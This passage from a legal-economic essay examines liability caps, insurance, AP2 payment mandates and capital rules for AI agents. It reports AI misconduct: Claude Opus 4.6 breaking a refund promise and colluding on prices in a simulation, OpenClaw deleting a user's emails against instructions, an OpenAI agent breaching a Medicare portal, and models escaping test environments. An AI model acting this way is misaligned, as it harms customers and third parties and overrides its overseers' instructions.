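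These measures would do less for victims than their supporters hope. Air Canada lost its argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, although no such statute was in place. A ban on personhood removes a defense that courts already reject, but it does not settle whether the user or the developer was careless. A legislature could also still cap an owner's liability through a scheme like Izumo's digital peculium, in which the owner is the only legal person. Ohio's rule about managers could matter more, because an AI-run company needs an AI manager.

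Holding humans responsible also fails when nobody can identify the responsible person. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question and replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that position, so full liability works for them only if registration or some other rule connects each agent to a person.

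### Would full liability deter useful agents?

Pagallo feared that people would hesitate to use helpful machines if they were liable for everything the machines did. Suppose an agent saves a shop $12,000 a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $65,000 loss. The expected loss is $650 a year, so the shop should still use the agent even under full liability. If the agent saved only $400 a year, full liability would discourage the shop from using it, and rightly, because the agent would be expected to cost the shop and other people more in total than it saved.

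Rapid adoption gives this reasoning some support. People have made well over a hundred million small payments through agents without any special cap on their liability. This support is weak because many users may not know they are exposed, and few have suffered a large loss.

Very large but unlikely losses are the more serious problem. A 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a $20 million loss costs $2,000 a year on average, but no small shop could pay such a claim. If the shop is a company, its owner could lose the business but would normally keep her house. Existing law therefore already caps the owner's loss, while leaving the company's whole business at risk, not just the agent's account. An owner who trades in her own name can form an ordinary company without waiting for a new kind designed for AI.

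Parties who want a cap on liability can agree to one by contract. The shop could offer the supplier terms that limit any claim to $10,000, and the supplier could refuse or charge more. The cap would not limit claims by people who had not agreed to it. Contract caps also tend to favor whoever writes the contract. If a developer's terms limit its liability to a year's subscription of $600, a shop that pays $65,000 because of the developer's mistake may recover only $600. Some countries, including Singapore, restrict such caps in certain cases.

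Unlike a cap on liability, insurance protects the user without reducing what the victim is owed. If the shop has $1 million of cover and owes $1.4 million, it must still pay the remaining $400,000 itself. But insurance can make a rare loss affordable, and an insurer that charges more for risky agents gives users a reason to choose safer ones. Gervais and Nay suggest mandatory insurance or a pooled compensation fund where fault is too hard to prove. Herbosch would use mandatory insurance where AI benefits people other than its developer and user, as driverless cars may do by making roads safer for everyone.

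Insurance may be hard to get at first. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, so a shop cannot assume that its ordinary business policy will pay. This is the best practical argument for a cap on liability. But a permanent cap would make victims pay for a gap in the insurance market, so the argument supports at most a temporary one, with a duty to insure as soon as insurers offer suitable policies.

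### The shop without a cap

If the supplier did not know about the agent's $10,000 limit, the shop owes $25,000 for the goods and keeps them. Who must pay for the $40,000 of damage to the stranger's website depends on who was at fault and which rule applies. We assume here that the law allows claims for this kind of damage and that both the shop and the developer can pay.

| Rule for the website damage | Shop pays in total | Developer pays | Stranger bears |
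|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and only the shop was careless | $65,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence, and only the developer was careless | $25,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Negligence, and nobody was careless | $25,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Strict liability for the developer | $25,000 | $40,000 | $0 |

Under the European directive the stranger could not claim from the developer if the website belonged to a business.

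In the third row the stranger recovers nothing, even though no cap applies. If the shop were strictly liable, but only up to the $10,000 in the account, the stranger would share that money with the supplier and get about $6,150. A stranger may therefore do better under strict liability with a low cap than under negligence with no cap.

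## The case for limits enforced by payment and identity systems

Liability rules, with or without a cap, determine who pays after an agent has done harm. Supporters of technical limits would rather prevent the harm, for example by having a bank refuse a payment before any money is lost.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, law professor Deven Desai and computer scientist Mark Riedl argue that payment and identity systems can limit what AI agents do. Agency law disciplines human agents largely through penalties, such as lost pay or damages, which do not deter software. But online sales depend on interfaces that other companies control, and those companies can refuse a purchase. To buy a book, an agent has to send the customer's details to the seller's system in the right format, and the card company then has to approve the payment. The seller's system can also require proof of whom the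 agent works for and what it may spend before accepting an order, whereas a human agent may lie about both.

In Desai and Riedl's main example, a historian called Marla asks an agent to find works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have pushed each other's prices up until the cheapest copy of a rare book costs $24 million, as happened with a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. The agent orders it, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit. Desai and Riedl add that sellers and banks can turn away an agent that causes too many disputes, so the company behind it has good reason to reduce its errors.

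This is convincing for a $24 million order, but most overspending is much smaller. In 2025 a *Washington Post* columnist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and no credit limit would have stopped that. A bank knows roughly how much a customer can repay, but it doesn't know what the customer wanted to buy. The payment system can block such a purchase only if it has the customer's instructions in a form that a computer can check.

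### How a signed mandate reaches the merchant

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, attaches such instructions to a purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for secure sign-in (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The FIDO Alliance says the current version, 0.2, added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

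Suppose a user wants a certain pair of sneakers for no more than $200. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one about what to buy (the checkout mandate) and one about paying for it (the payment mandate).
2. A screen that runs ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the drafts to the user. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
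3. The user leaves. The agent finds the sneakers, and the merchant sends a signed checkout with the exact items and price.
4. The agent uses its own key to sign two "closed" mandates, which cover only this order and this payment.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the user's card or account details. If everything matches, the provider issues a token for the purchase.
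6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which compares the order with what the user approved. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The merchant and the processor send back signed receipts.

| Limit | Where the user's approval records it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: acceptable items, quantities and merchants | Checkout mandate | Merchant |
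| Amount: a range for each payment, a total budget for several | Payment mandate | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Time: when the authority expires | Both mandates | Whoever receives them |

A sample mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets a maximum of $200, names one merchant and expires after an hour. The agent signs a payment of $199 within that hour. If the payment were $201, the credential provider would have to refuse it, even if the agent thought it was a good deal. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a company must also refuse if it does not recognize one of the limits. The merchant can then ask the user to come back and approve the order herself.

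The mandates and receipts can later serve as evidence in a dispute, showing what the user approved, what the merchant offered and what the agent accepted. Each contains a short code computed from another document in the chain, so changing the price later would break the match. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover how to resolve the dispute, or how long anyone must keep the records. The protocol is meant to give payment networks the evidence to work out who is accountable, and leaves that decision to them.

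The system also has gaps. AP2 recommends a short expiry but does not require one. A total budget works only if someone adds up all the payments. If a $1,000 mandate allowed two cards from different providers, and each provider counted only its own payments, the agent could spend $2,000.

The signature may also be weaker evidence of what the user approved than it seems. AP2 allows the company that supplies the agent to sign for the user after obtaining her approval. If she later says she approved $200 but the mandate allows $2,000, the only signature on it is from the company she is in dispute with. A signature from her own bank's app would be better evidence.

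Finally, both sides have to use the system. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for online shopping, activates the mandates only if the merchant and the agent's platform both support them.

### Cards, wallets and delegated credentials

Card networks are building similar controls. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token in place of the card number, so the network can recognize the agent's purchases and apply the cardholder's limits to them. Mastercard has also developed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user agreed to. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, thinks it complements AP2, which standardizes how users give consent, by standardizing the evidence of that consent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is turning the two into common specifications, so the schemes may end up similar.

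A prefunded wallet is simpler. An agent with $10,000 in stablecoins cannot pay out $10,001, and nobody has to read a mandate to enforce that. But the wallet alone does not restrict what the agent buys. Someone who pays in stablecoins also usually depends on the recipient for a refund, whereas a cardholder can dispute the charge. Users can combine a wallet with mandates. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes an extension that lets agents pay from crypto wallets under AP2, using the x402 protocol.

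Agents also need access to things other than money, such as a calendar or a customer database. A user who hands over a password lets the agent do everything she can do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a delegated credential instead. They build on OpenID Connect and OAuth, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The agent would carry a token that identifies the user, a token that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and states what the agent may do and for how long. A website could check all three tokens before letting the agent in.

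With such a credential, a shop could let its agent read the stock database for a week without being able to change it. Matt Robb could have let Muse draft messages about his keyboard but not send them. But once an agent is allowed to send messages, the credential does not control what the agent promises in them. South and colleagues also propose translating plain-language instructions into permissions a computer can enforce. This saves the user work, but she has to notice any mistakes in the translation.

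### When consumers can get their money back

Payment law already caps what consumers lose to thieves. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards, bank transfers, prepaid accounts and payments between individuals, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. A consumer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. If she doesn't report a theft within 60 days of receiving the bank statement that shows it, she can lose everything the thief takes after that, until she reports it. The limit for credit cards is $50.

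In the European Union, the bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss from a lost or stolen card, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. These liability caps are mandatory for the bank, but they mainly protect consumers, so most of them would not help a shop.

The outcome is less clear if a consumer tells her agent to spend up to $100 on headphones and it spends $900. Regulation E, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer makes without "actual authority" and that gives the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or code. The official commentary applies this exclusion to relatives and co-workers. If you lend your brother your debit card for groceries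 and he buys a television, you bear the loss, unless you had already told the bank that he could no longer use the card.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and treats liability between users and banks as largely settled. Someone who gives an agent her credentials is responsible for what it spends, unless she has told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. Goodwin expects the harder disputes to be between users and the platforms that run the agents.

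The CBA, a trade association of American retail banks, however, concluded after a symposium that it is unclear how the existing rules apply to payments by agents. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that banks must also correct an "incorrect" transfer, and may have to pay for agents' mistakes.

Goodwin's reading seems right for a consumer who simply gives the agent her card number. She bears the $900 if the software is her tool, as DeMott argues, because she then made the payment herself. She also bears it if the law treats the software like the brother, because the exclusion then applies.

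A signed mandate could change that. If it allowed only $100 and the bank still let $900 through, the consumer would have a strong claim, because she never gave the agent the means to spend $900 and the bank could see her limit. But if the mandate allowed $1,000 and she mentioned the $100 limit only in a chat with the agent, she would probably lose. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

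European law leads to a similar result, because a payment is authorized only if the customer consented in the form she had agreed with her bank. If she authorizes a card payment without fixing the exact amount, and the charge is higher than she could reasonably have expected, she can ask for a refund within eight weeks. This rule is useful for hotel and car rental bills, where the final amount is unknown at the start, and it may fit agents well for the same reason. But European banks usually have to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to a specific amount and recipient, which is difficult if the agent has not chosen either yet.

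Major American banks are trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts, and lawyers expect litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Regulators are reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair (PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026)). Visa's October 2026 rules gave agent platforms new duties but created no separate rules for disputes over agents' purchases, according to Chargeflow, which handles such disputes for merchants.

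### What agents have done with money

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. Desai and Riedl cite reports that customers talked it into selling at a loss, and that it hoarded tungsten cubes for a fridge meant for snacks and drinks. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

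A list of approved products would have prevented the tungsten purchases but not the discounts, which cost the shop money without any payment leaving its account.

Later in 2025 the shop ran on newer models with better tools and mostly made money. But the agent was still ready to promise a fixed price for a large delivery of onions the following January, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A bank could not have blocked either offer, because making it involved no payment.

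Andon Labs also compares models in a simulation where each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, a record at the time. It told one customer that it would refund her, then decided to keep the money. In a version with several competing agents, it arranged with its rivals to keep prices up. Better models may fix the office shop's mistakes, which looked like poor judgment, but Opus 4.6 did well partly by breaking its word, and a spending limit can't make an agent pay what it owes.

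Simulated markets also show that agents can stay within budget and still spend badly. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built a marketplace where 100 agents bought from 300 others. Buyers tended to take the first acceptable offer without comparing the rest. Manipulative sellers got some models to send them all their payments. A list of trusted merchants would have helped if the user had known in advance which sellers to trust.

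These tests used small sums or play money, and the participants often tried to trick the agents, so the results are weak evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary trade. They are still good evidence of what a payment control can miss.

### Promises, damage and false statements

Agents can create debts without making a payment. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market in San Francisco, hires staff. A payment limit could stop Luna from paying them, but the owner of the business would still owe their wages. Desai and Riedl mention an online business whose founder honored the wrong prices its AI tools had quoted to customers. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt for what its chatbot told him about bereavement fares.

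An agent can even do harm by spending less. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which purchasing agents for different buyers agree on the most they will pay suppliers. Every payment would be within its limit, but the buyers might still be sued for price fixing.

Access controls can prevent some damage that payment controls cannot. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them through that system. But users often grant wide permissions because a restricted agent is less useful. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, can use email, a web browser and the command line. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta had to step in when OpenClaw ignored her instructions and deleted her emails. Desai and Riedl accept that each additional interface increases the risk of a mistake. They also rely on training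 that makes models less willing to do harm. Such training makes a harmful act less likely, but it does not block the act the way a declined payment blocks a purchase.

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can show that someone technically authorized an agent, but not whether that authority was valid or who is legally responsible. Suppose a junior clerk signs a mandate for $50,000 of equipment, but company policy allows her to spend only $500. Even if every signature matches, the company and the seller can still dispute whether the order binds the company.

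### A modern version of the master's letter

A signed AP2 mandate works much like the order behind the Roman *actio quod iussu*. In such an order, which could be a letter, a master authorized a merchant to deal with his slave and accepted full liability. The mandate likewise makes it easier to prove what the user authorized, which helps the user if the agent exceeded the mandate and the merchant if it did not.

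Automatic checks also make an agent's authority easier to verify than it was under Roman law, when people who dealt with a ship's captain had to find out for themselves what his appointment covered. A merchant's computer can compare an order with a mandate almost instantly. This is probably the best argument for the technical view.

A prefunded wallet looks more like the peculium, since both set money aside for an intermediary to trade with. But the peculium also capped what the master owed, and no court has to limit a wallet owner's liability to the wallet's balance.

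### The shop with an enforced limit

Even if the shop's payment system strictly enforced its agent's $10,000 limit, the agent could still order the $25,000 of goods on credit, because it pays nothing when it orders and there is no payment for the system to refuse. The shop would still owe $65,000. It might escape the supplier's claim if the supplier had known about the limit, but the supplier would not necessarily learn of it through AP2. The spending limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, while the merchant, here the supplier, checks the checkout mandate.

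If the supplier requires payment before delivery, the payment system blocks the $25,000 payment and the supplier ships nothing. The shop then owes only the $40,000 for damage to the stranger's website, if it is liable for that damage. A supplier that sells on credit could get the same result by checking a mandate that lists the permitted quantities and refusing the order. The $10,000 limit must apply to the total, because if it applied to each payment separately, the agent could buy the same goods in three orders of about $8,333.

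None of this changes what the stranger can claim. To protect the website, the shop would need a different control, such as a limit on how many requests its agent can send to any site in a minute. Such a limit could save the shop $40,000, more than the payment limit could.

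## Whether strangers harmed by an agent should be bound by a cap

When technical limits fail and an agent does damage, someone has to bear the loss. The usual defense of a cap on liability is that creditors accept it. That is true of the supplier, which can refuse an agent's order, charge more or ask for security. The owner of the damaged website had no such choice, and probably didn't know about the agent until the site went down.

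Binding strangers to the cap therefore requires a justification other than consent. The usual one is that full liability would ruin some users and discourage others from using agents that do more good than harm.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of the public ones, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance program Medicare. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

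OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. The agency could hardly have demanded security against an agent it did not know about. Its staff then had to confirm and repair the weakness, and the government set up a taskforce and a review.

Patients would have had even less connection to any agreement with OpenAI. If a similar agent exposed 10,000 people's records and each person lost $50, the harm would total $500,000, and a $10,000 fund would pay each person $1. An agent that only does research may need no fund, so the money set aside for an agent's work is a very poor guide to the harm it can do.

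This was not the only case. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and breached other organizations, and that nobody was sure who was liable. These incidents happened while developers were testing the models, so they are weak evidence of how often a shop's buying agent will hurt outsiders. But they show that anyone with a server on the internet can become an involuntary creditor. They also show that a cap would protect not just small users but also companies like OpenAI, which could easily pay more than any agent's fund contains.

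### Unlimited liability for torts

The best-known argument against capping strangers' claims comes from company law. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman argue that shareholders should pay for a company's torts when the company cannot. They would keep limited liability for contracts, because a lender can set its terms after looking at the company's assets, and shareholders can offer a personal guarantee to get cheaper credit. Under limited liability for torts, however, the amount an accident victim can recover depends on how much money the owners chose to put into the company.

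Each shareholder would pay in proportion to his or her stake. In one of their examples, a wealthy investor owns 5% of a hotel company, and a fire causes $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. The investor would owe $10 million, whereas under the rule for ordinary partners she could owe the whole $200 million.

There are precedents for letting strangers recover more than the cap. From 1849 to 1931, California made shareholders liable in proportion to their stakes, for contract debts as well as torts, and its economy still grew. Before 1855, English companies generally could not get limited liability, so many wrote a limit into their contracts. Hansmann and Kraakman take this practice as evidence that a cap suits people who make contracts, and presume that the contractual limits did not bind accident victims.

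If the law treated the shop's agent this way, the supplier could collect only from the $10,000 account, while the stranger could pursue the shop for the full $40,000. The total the shop pays would depend on who has first claim on the account. Hansmann and Kraakman would put contract creditors first. The supplier would then take the $10,000 and the stranger would collect $40,000 from the shop's other assets, so the shop would pay $50,000 in total. If the two shared the account in proportion to their claims, the shop would pay about $43,850.

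Their ranking works well if the shop is rich. If the shop had only $20,000 besides the account, the stranger would get $20,000 under their ranking and about $26,150 with equal sharing. For agents whose users may have little money, it seems better not to rank the stranger last.

### A precaution that the owner won't buy

A cap also affects whether the accident happens. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because that is all he can lose. A legal cap has the same effect on someone who could pay more.

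Suppose a precaution costs $6 per job and cuts the chance of a $1,000 loss to a stranger from 3% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $30 to $10, so spending $6 saves $20. An owner liable for the whole loss will take the precaution. If a cap limits liability to $200, the owner's expected payments fall only from $6 to $2, so the owner won't spend $6 to save $4.

The rule on fault also matters. Because a careful owner pays nothing under negligence, taking care saves more than it does under strict liability.

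| Cap on liability | What the $6 precaution saves the owner under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $3 | $4.50 |
| $200 | $4 | $6 |
| $250 | $5 | $7.50 |
| $400 | $8 | $12 |
| None | $20 | $30 |

In this example, the precaution is worthwhile for the owner if the cap is above $300 under strict liability, or above $200 under negligence. Shavell also finds that, in general, having too few assets weakens incentives less under negligence. But this assumes that a court can tell whether the owner took the precaution, which may be difficult with an AI agent. Under negligence, the stranger also bears the remaining 1% risk alone.

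A cap can also encourage people to use agents for jobs that are not worth doing. Suppose a job earns the owner $12 but costs $16 in care and expected harm, even with the precaution. Nobody should do it, but an owner with a $200 cap who skips the precaution expects to pay only $6, and so goes ahead.

A cap makes liability insurance less attractive. If the person with $30,000 faces a 1% chance of a $100,000 liability, full insurance at a fair price costs $1,000, of which $700 covers losses he would not have borne himself. Shavell finds that cautious people with few assets may rationally go without insurance, and that people who care only about their average gain will not buy any. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer can see how careful they are. If it can't, the requirement can weaken their reasons to take care, as Shavell warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*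 (2005).

### The best replies

Defenders of limited liability have often worried about how stock markets would respond to its removal. Joseph Grundfest predicted that shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors whom courts could not reach, such as foreigners. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) set out his argument in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* and reply that a government could require, say, 60% of the shareholders in risky industries to be within reach of its courts. That rule might be awkward to enforce for a large oil company, but the problem matters much less for the user of an AI agent, who is usually one identifiable person or firm. In Delaware's proposed trial, the single owner of an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) would itself be a business, and Hansmann and Kraakman think their argument applies most simply to a company with a single corporate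 owner.

A more serious problem is that dangerous businesses might move to owners who have nothing to lose. *Death of Liability* compares the liability system to a poker game in which players who keep their chips off the table can still win. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that many such owners exist in industries such as chemicals, because they would need enough money to finance a plant but too little to pay for a disaster. This argument does not apply to AI agents, because almost anyone can afford to run one, and many of those people could not pay a $40,000 judgment.

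Larger firms might also hire such people to run their agents, though perhaps less often than one would expect. Schwarcz argues that deals of this kind between unrelated parties rarely justify their costs, though owners have a reason to set up such structures among their own companies. *Liability and organizational choice* adds that a nearly insolvent contractor takes less care, which may cost the firm that hired it more than it saves. That some users cannot pay is a reason to require insurance or a deposit, but not to protect users who can pay.

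Insurance figures can understate the harm that companies leave unpaid. Hansmann and Kraakman cite an estimate from the insurer Aetna that only about 100 claims a year used up the full cover on any of its 350,000 ordinary business policies, which might suggest that companies seldom leave victims unpaid. But Hansmann and Kraakman point out that victims often settle for less when they know the company cannot pay more.

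The strongest reply is that full liability can be unfair to small owners. A shopkeeper who trades in her own name could lose her savings over a mistake by software she didn't design, while the website might belong to a huge company that could easily absorb the loss. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that victims or their insurers should sometimes bear a loss, and that courts might reduce damages for a small firm, but they object to letting the defendant limit damages in advance by choosing how much to put in a company. A judge can consider how careful the shopkeeper was and who can better bear the loss, whereas a cap set at the balance of her agent's account takes neither into account.

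### What the older regimes gave strangers

Contrary to the argument from consent, all three older regimes made strangers accept some limit, but each gave strangers something else to collect from.

| Regime | Person who made a contract | Injured stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Roman master whose slave traded without his authority | Up to the value of the fund | Full damages, or the slave if the master preferred to surrender him |
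| Shipowner under the 1976 convention | The full price of supplies | Up to a limit based on the ship's size |
| Limited partnership | The firm's assets and the general partner's wealth | The same |

The maritime convention nearly reverses the argument from consent, since it caps only the stranger's claim. One possible defense is that ships collide with other ships. An owner who recovers too little after one collision may pay too little after the next, so the rule could even out among shipowners. This defense doesn't apply to people who own no ships, such as the construction workers on the Baltimore bridge.

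AI agents raise the same difficulty. Two shops whose agents sometimes overload each other's websites might both prefer a cap, but a patient whose medical records leak gets nothing in return for accepting one.

The limited partnership treated strangers better than the other two regimes if the general partner was rich. Hansmann and Kraakman would still remove limited partners' protection against tort claims. They expect companies would otherwise reorganize as limited partnerships whose general partner has few assets.

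### People outside the Delaware test

Delaware's draft bill partly answers the argument from consent. An AIC could deal only with organizations that had received its disclosure, but it could harm many others. For example, while looking up addresses to plan a grocer's deliveries, an AIC's agent could overload the booking system of a hospital that never received the disclosure.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft requires an applicant to describe the risks to the public and to anyone who is not a counterparty, and to explain how it will protect third parties' data. But when the committee decides whether to admit the applicant, it must make sure only that the plan protects a counterparty if the test fails, not an outsider like the hospital. The company may buy liability insurance but does not have to.

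The owner's shield covers any "debt, obligation, or other liability" of the AIC, with no exception for accidents. The hospital's one argument from the wording would be that the disclosure must say the shield applies "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation", and the hospital took part in no transaction. A court might answer that this phrase only specifies what the AIC must put in its notice. If legislators want the shield to bind only people who received the notice, they should say so in the section that creates it.

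The hospital could still sue the owner for the owner's own carelessness, and it might persuade a court to make the owner add capital to the AIC. But if the hospital is in another state, that state's law might decide whether the AIC is liable for the accident, while the draft applies Delaware law to whether the owner has to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman warned against this arrangement in 1991. A state that earns fees from companies has a reason to limit what victims elsewhere can collect, and they imagined Delaware capping every company's tort liability at $5,000. They would apply the law of the place where the harm happened.

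### Does clicking "I agree" make someone a voluntary creditor?

The Delaware trial excludes individual customers, but a wider law might include them. Suppose a shop run by an AI agent sells a $300 heater online, and the buyer clicks through a notice that limits all claims to the company's $10,000.

Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether buyers of this kind could assess the risk before the injury and refuse it. If the heater never arrives, it is reasonable to treat the buyer as a voluntary creditor, because she knew she was paying in advance and can lose only $300. If it catches fire and does $60,000 of damage to her kitchen, the click is poor evidence that she had weighed the chance of a fire against the company's assets. Courts already treat many product injuries as torts even though the victim bought the product. The cap should probably not limit her claim for the fire damage, and it certainly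 should not limit the claim of a neighbor whose wall also burns.

By this test, even a business that received the basic Delaware notice could not give informed consent, because the notice does not have to state how much money the AIC has.

Cheng (2014), in *An Economic Analysis of Limited Shareholder Liability in Contractual Claims*, rejects the idea that contract creditors deserve less protection because they had a chance to negotiate. He proposes unlimited liability for contract claims against closely held companies (those with few owners). If he is right, a supplier who contracts with an agent and a stranger harmed by one are more alike than the argument from consent assumes, and this is a reason to protect both.

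AI agents could make consent to a cap more meaningful. People rarely read notices, but a buying agent could check every seller in a register like Katz's and refuse to deal with any whose fund is smaller than the likely loss. This would help buyers, but not people harmed by an agent they never dealt with.

### What evidence would settle it

Hansmann and Kraakman accept that the merits of limited liability depend on facts that are hard to establish. The two that matter most here are whether owners take fewer precautions when their liability is capped, and whether they give up agents that are worth using when it is not.

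There is some evidence on the first from other industries. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied American factories after a Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. The affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in reducing pollution. Factories differ from software agents in many ways, but a similar comparison of agents' owners before and after a change in the law would be informative.

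Regulators would need to record the estimated harm as well as the payment, because counting unpaid judgments would miss some uncompensated harm. If an AIC with $10,000 does $100,000 of damage, the victim may settle for $9,000, and the company will appear to have paid its debts.

The Delaware trial is probably too small to measure accidents directly. If 50 companies took part for two years, and each had a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, the trial would produce one accident on average. It could instead measure precautions, such as how much testing the owners did and how much insurance they bought. Researchers would have to compare the owners with similar firms that use agents without a cap, and allow for the possibility that firms willing to join a supervised trial are more careful than most. If the capped owners took as much care as the others, the argument about incentives would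 be much weaker, but the hospital would still not have agreed to the cap.

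## How much capital is needed when agents can be copied

A legislature could keep a cap on owners' liability and still protect strangers by requiring each company that uses an AI agent to hold a minimum amount of money, as the Delaware draft would. This works best if companies are expensive to create and few of them fail at the same time. Companies run by software are unlikely to meet either condition.

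Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a November paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca treats legal personhood for an AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners and developers would still take enough care. He finds that owners can split a business among many companies that each hold little money, that one defect in a shared model can make all of them fail together, and that the usual capital rules may do almost nothing to prevent this.

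### One business in twenty companies

Suppose an owner runs twenty delivery agents through one company with $1,000,000. One agent does $800,000 of damage, and the company pays in full. If the owner had instead set up twenty companies, each with one agent and $50,000, the victim could collect only $50,000, or 6.25% of the claim. The owner would keep the $950,000 in the other nineteen. A legal minimum of $50,000 per company would not prevent this, because all twenty companies would meet it.

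The split also gives the owner less reason to be careful. If each agent has a 1% chance a year of doing that much damage, the single company can expect to pay about $149,000 a year, and the twenty companies only $10,000 between them. Suppose a safety check costs $2,000 a year per agent and halves the chance of an accident. The check is worth buying because it prevents $4,000 of expected damage per agent. It saves the owner about $3,600 per agent in the single company, but only $250 after the split. This is the judgment-proof problem again, except that the owner has the money to pay and has put it out of claimants' reach.

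Zucca finds that the owner keeps most of the protection even with a few agents in each company. With four companies, each with five agents and $250,000, the victim would collect $250,000. The owner would save $550,000 compared with the single company, nearly three quarters of what the full split would save. Fees would hardly discourage even the full split, since Delaware charges an ordinary LLC $300 a year and the nineteen extra companies would cost $5,700 a year.

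There are also legitimate reasons to split a business. A supplier to one of the twenty companies need not worry that an accident at another will use up the money it is owed. Ulpian gave much the same reason for keeping the creditors of a slave's two shops apart. But the split doesn't help a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot.

### Taxis and ships

Owners split businesses like this long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had badly injured Walkovszky, a pedestrian. Carlton held shares in ten companies, each with two taxis and only the minimum insurance required by law, $10,000 per taxi. Walkovszky argued that the ten companies shared their finances, supplies, repairs, staff and garages and were really one business.

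New York's highest court held that Walkovszky's complaint, as written, did not justify a claim against Carlton personally. The majority said that a company's lack of money was not enough to make its owner liable, and that the legislature should raise the compulsory insurance if it was too low. They accepted that a victim might be able to collect from all ten companies if the companies operated as one, but to reach Carlton's own money, Walkovszky had to show that Carlton was carrying on the business in his personal capacity. Judge Keating dissented because he thought that people who deliberately kept companies short of money, in a business that was bound to injure someone, should personally pay for the injuries. Walkovszky later rewrote his complaint, and the courts let the new version proceed.

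Combining the ten companies might not have helped him much. Suppose his injuries came to $150,000 and each company had $5,000 besides its insurance. He would collect $15,000 from one company, including $10,000 of insurance. He would collect only $60,000 from all ten, because the insurance on the other taxis did not cover this accident. An owner who regularly takes the profits out of every company leaves little to combine.

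American courts can make owners pay a company's debts ("piercing the corporate veil") to prevent fraud or injustice. Chesterman thinks company law already struggles with the risks that limited liability encourages, and that a similar shield for AI would make the problem worse. In *Walkovszky*, the court did not consider splitting a taxi fleet among ten companies to be fraud in itself, which supports that concern.

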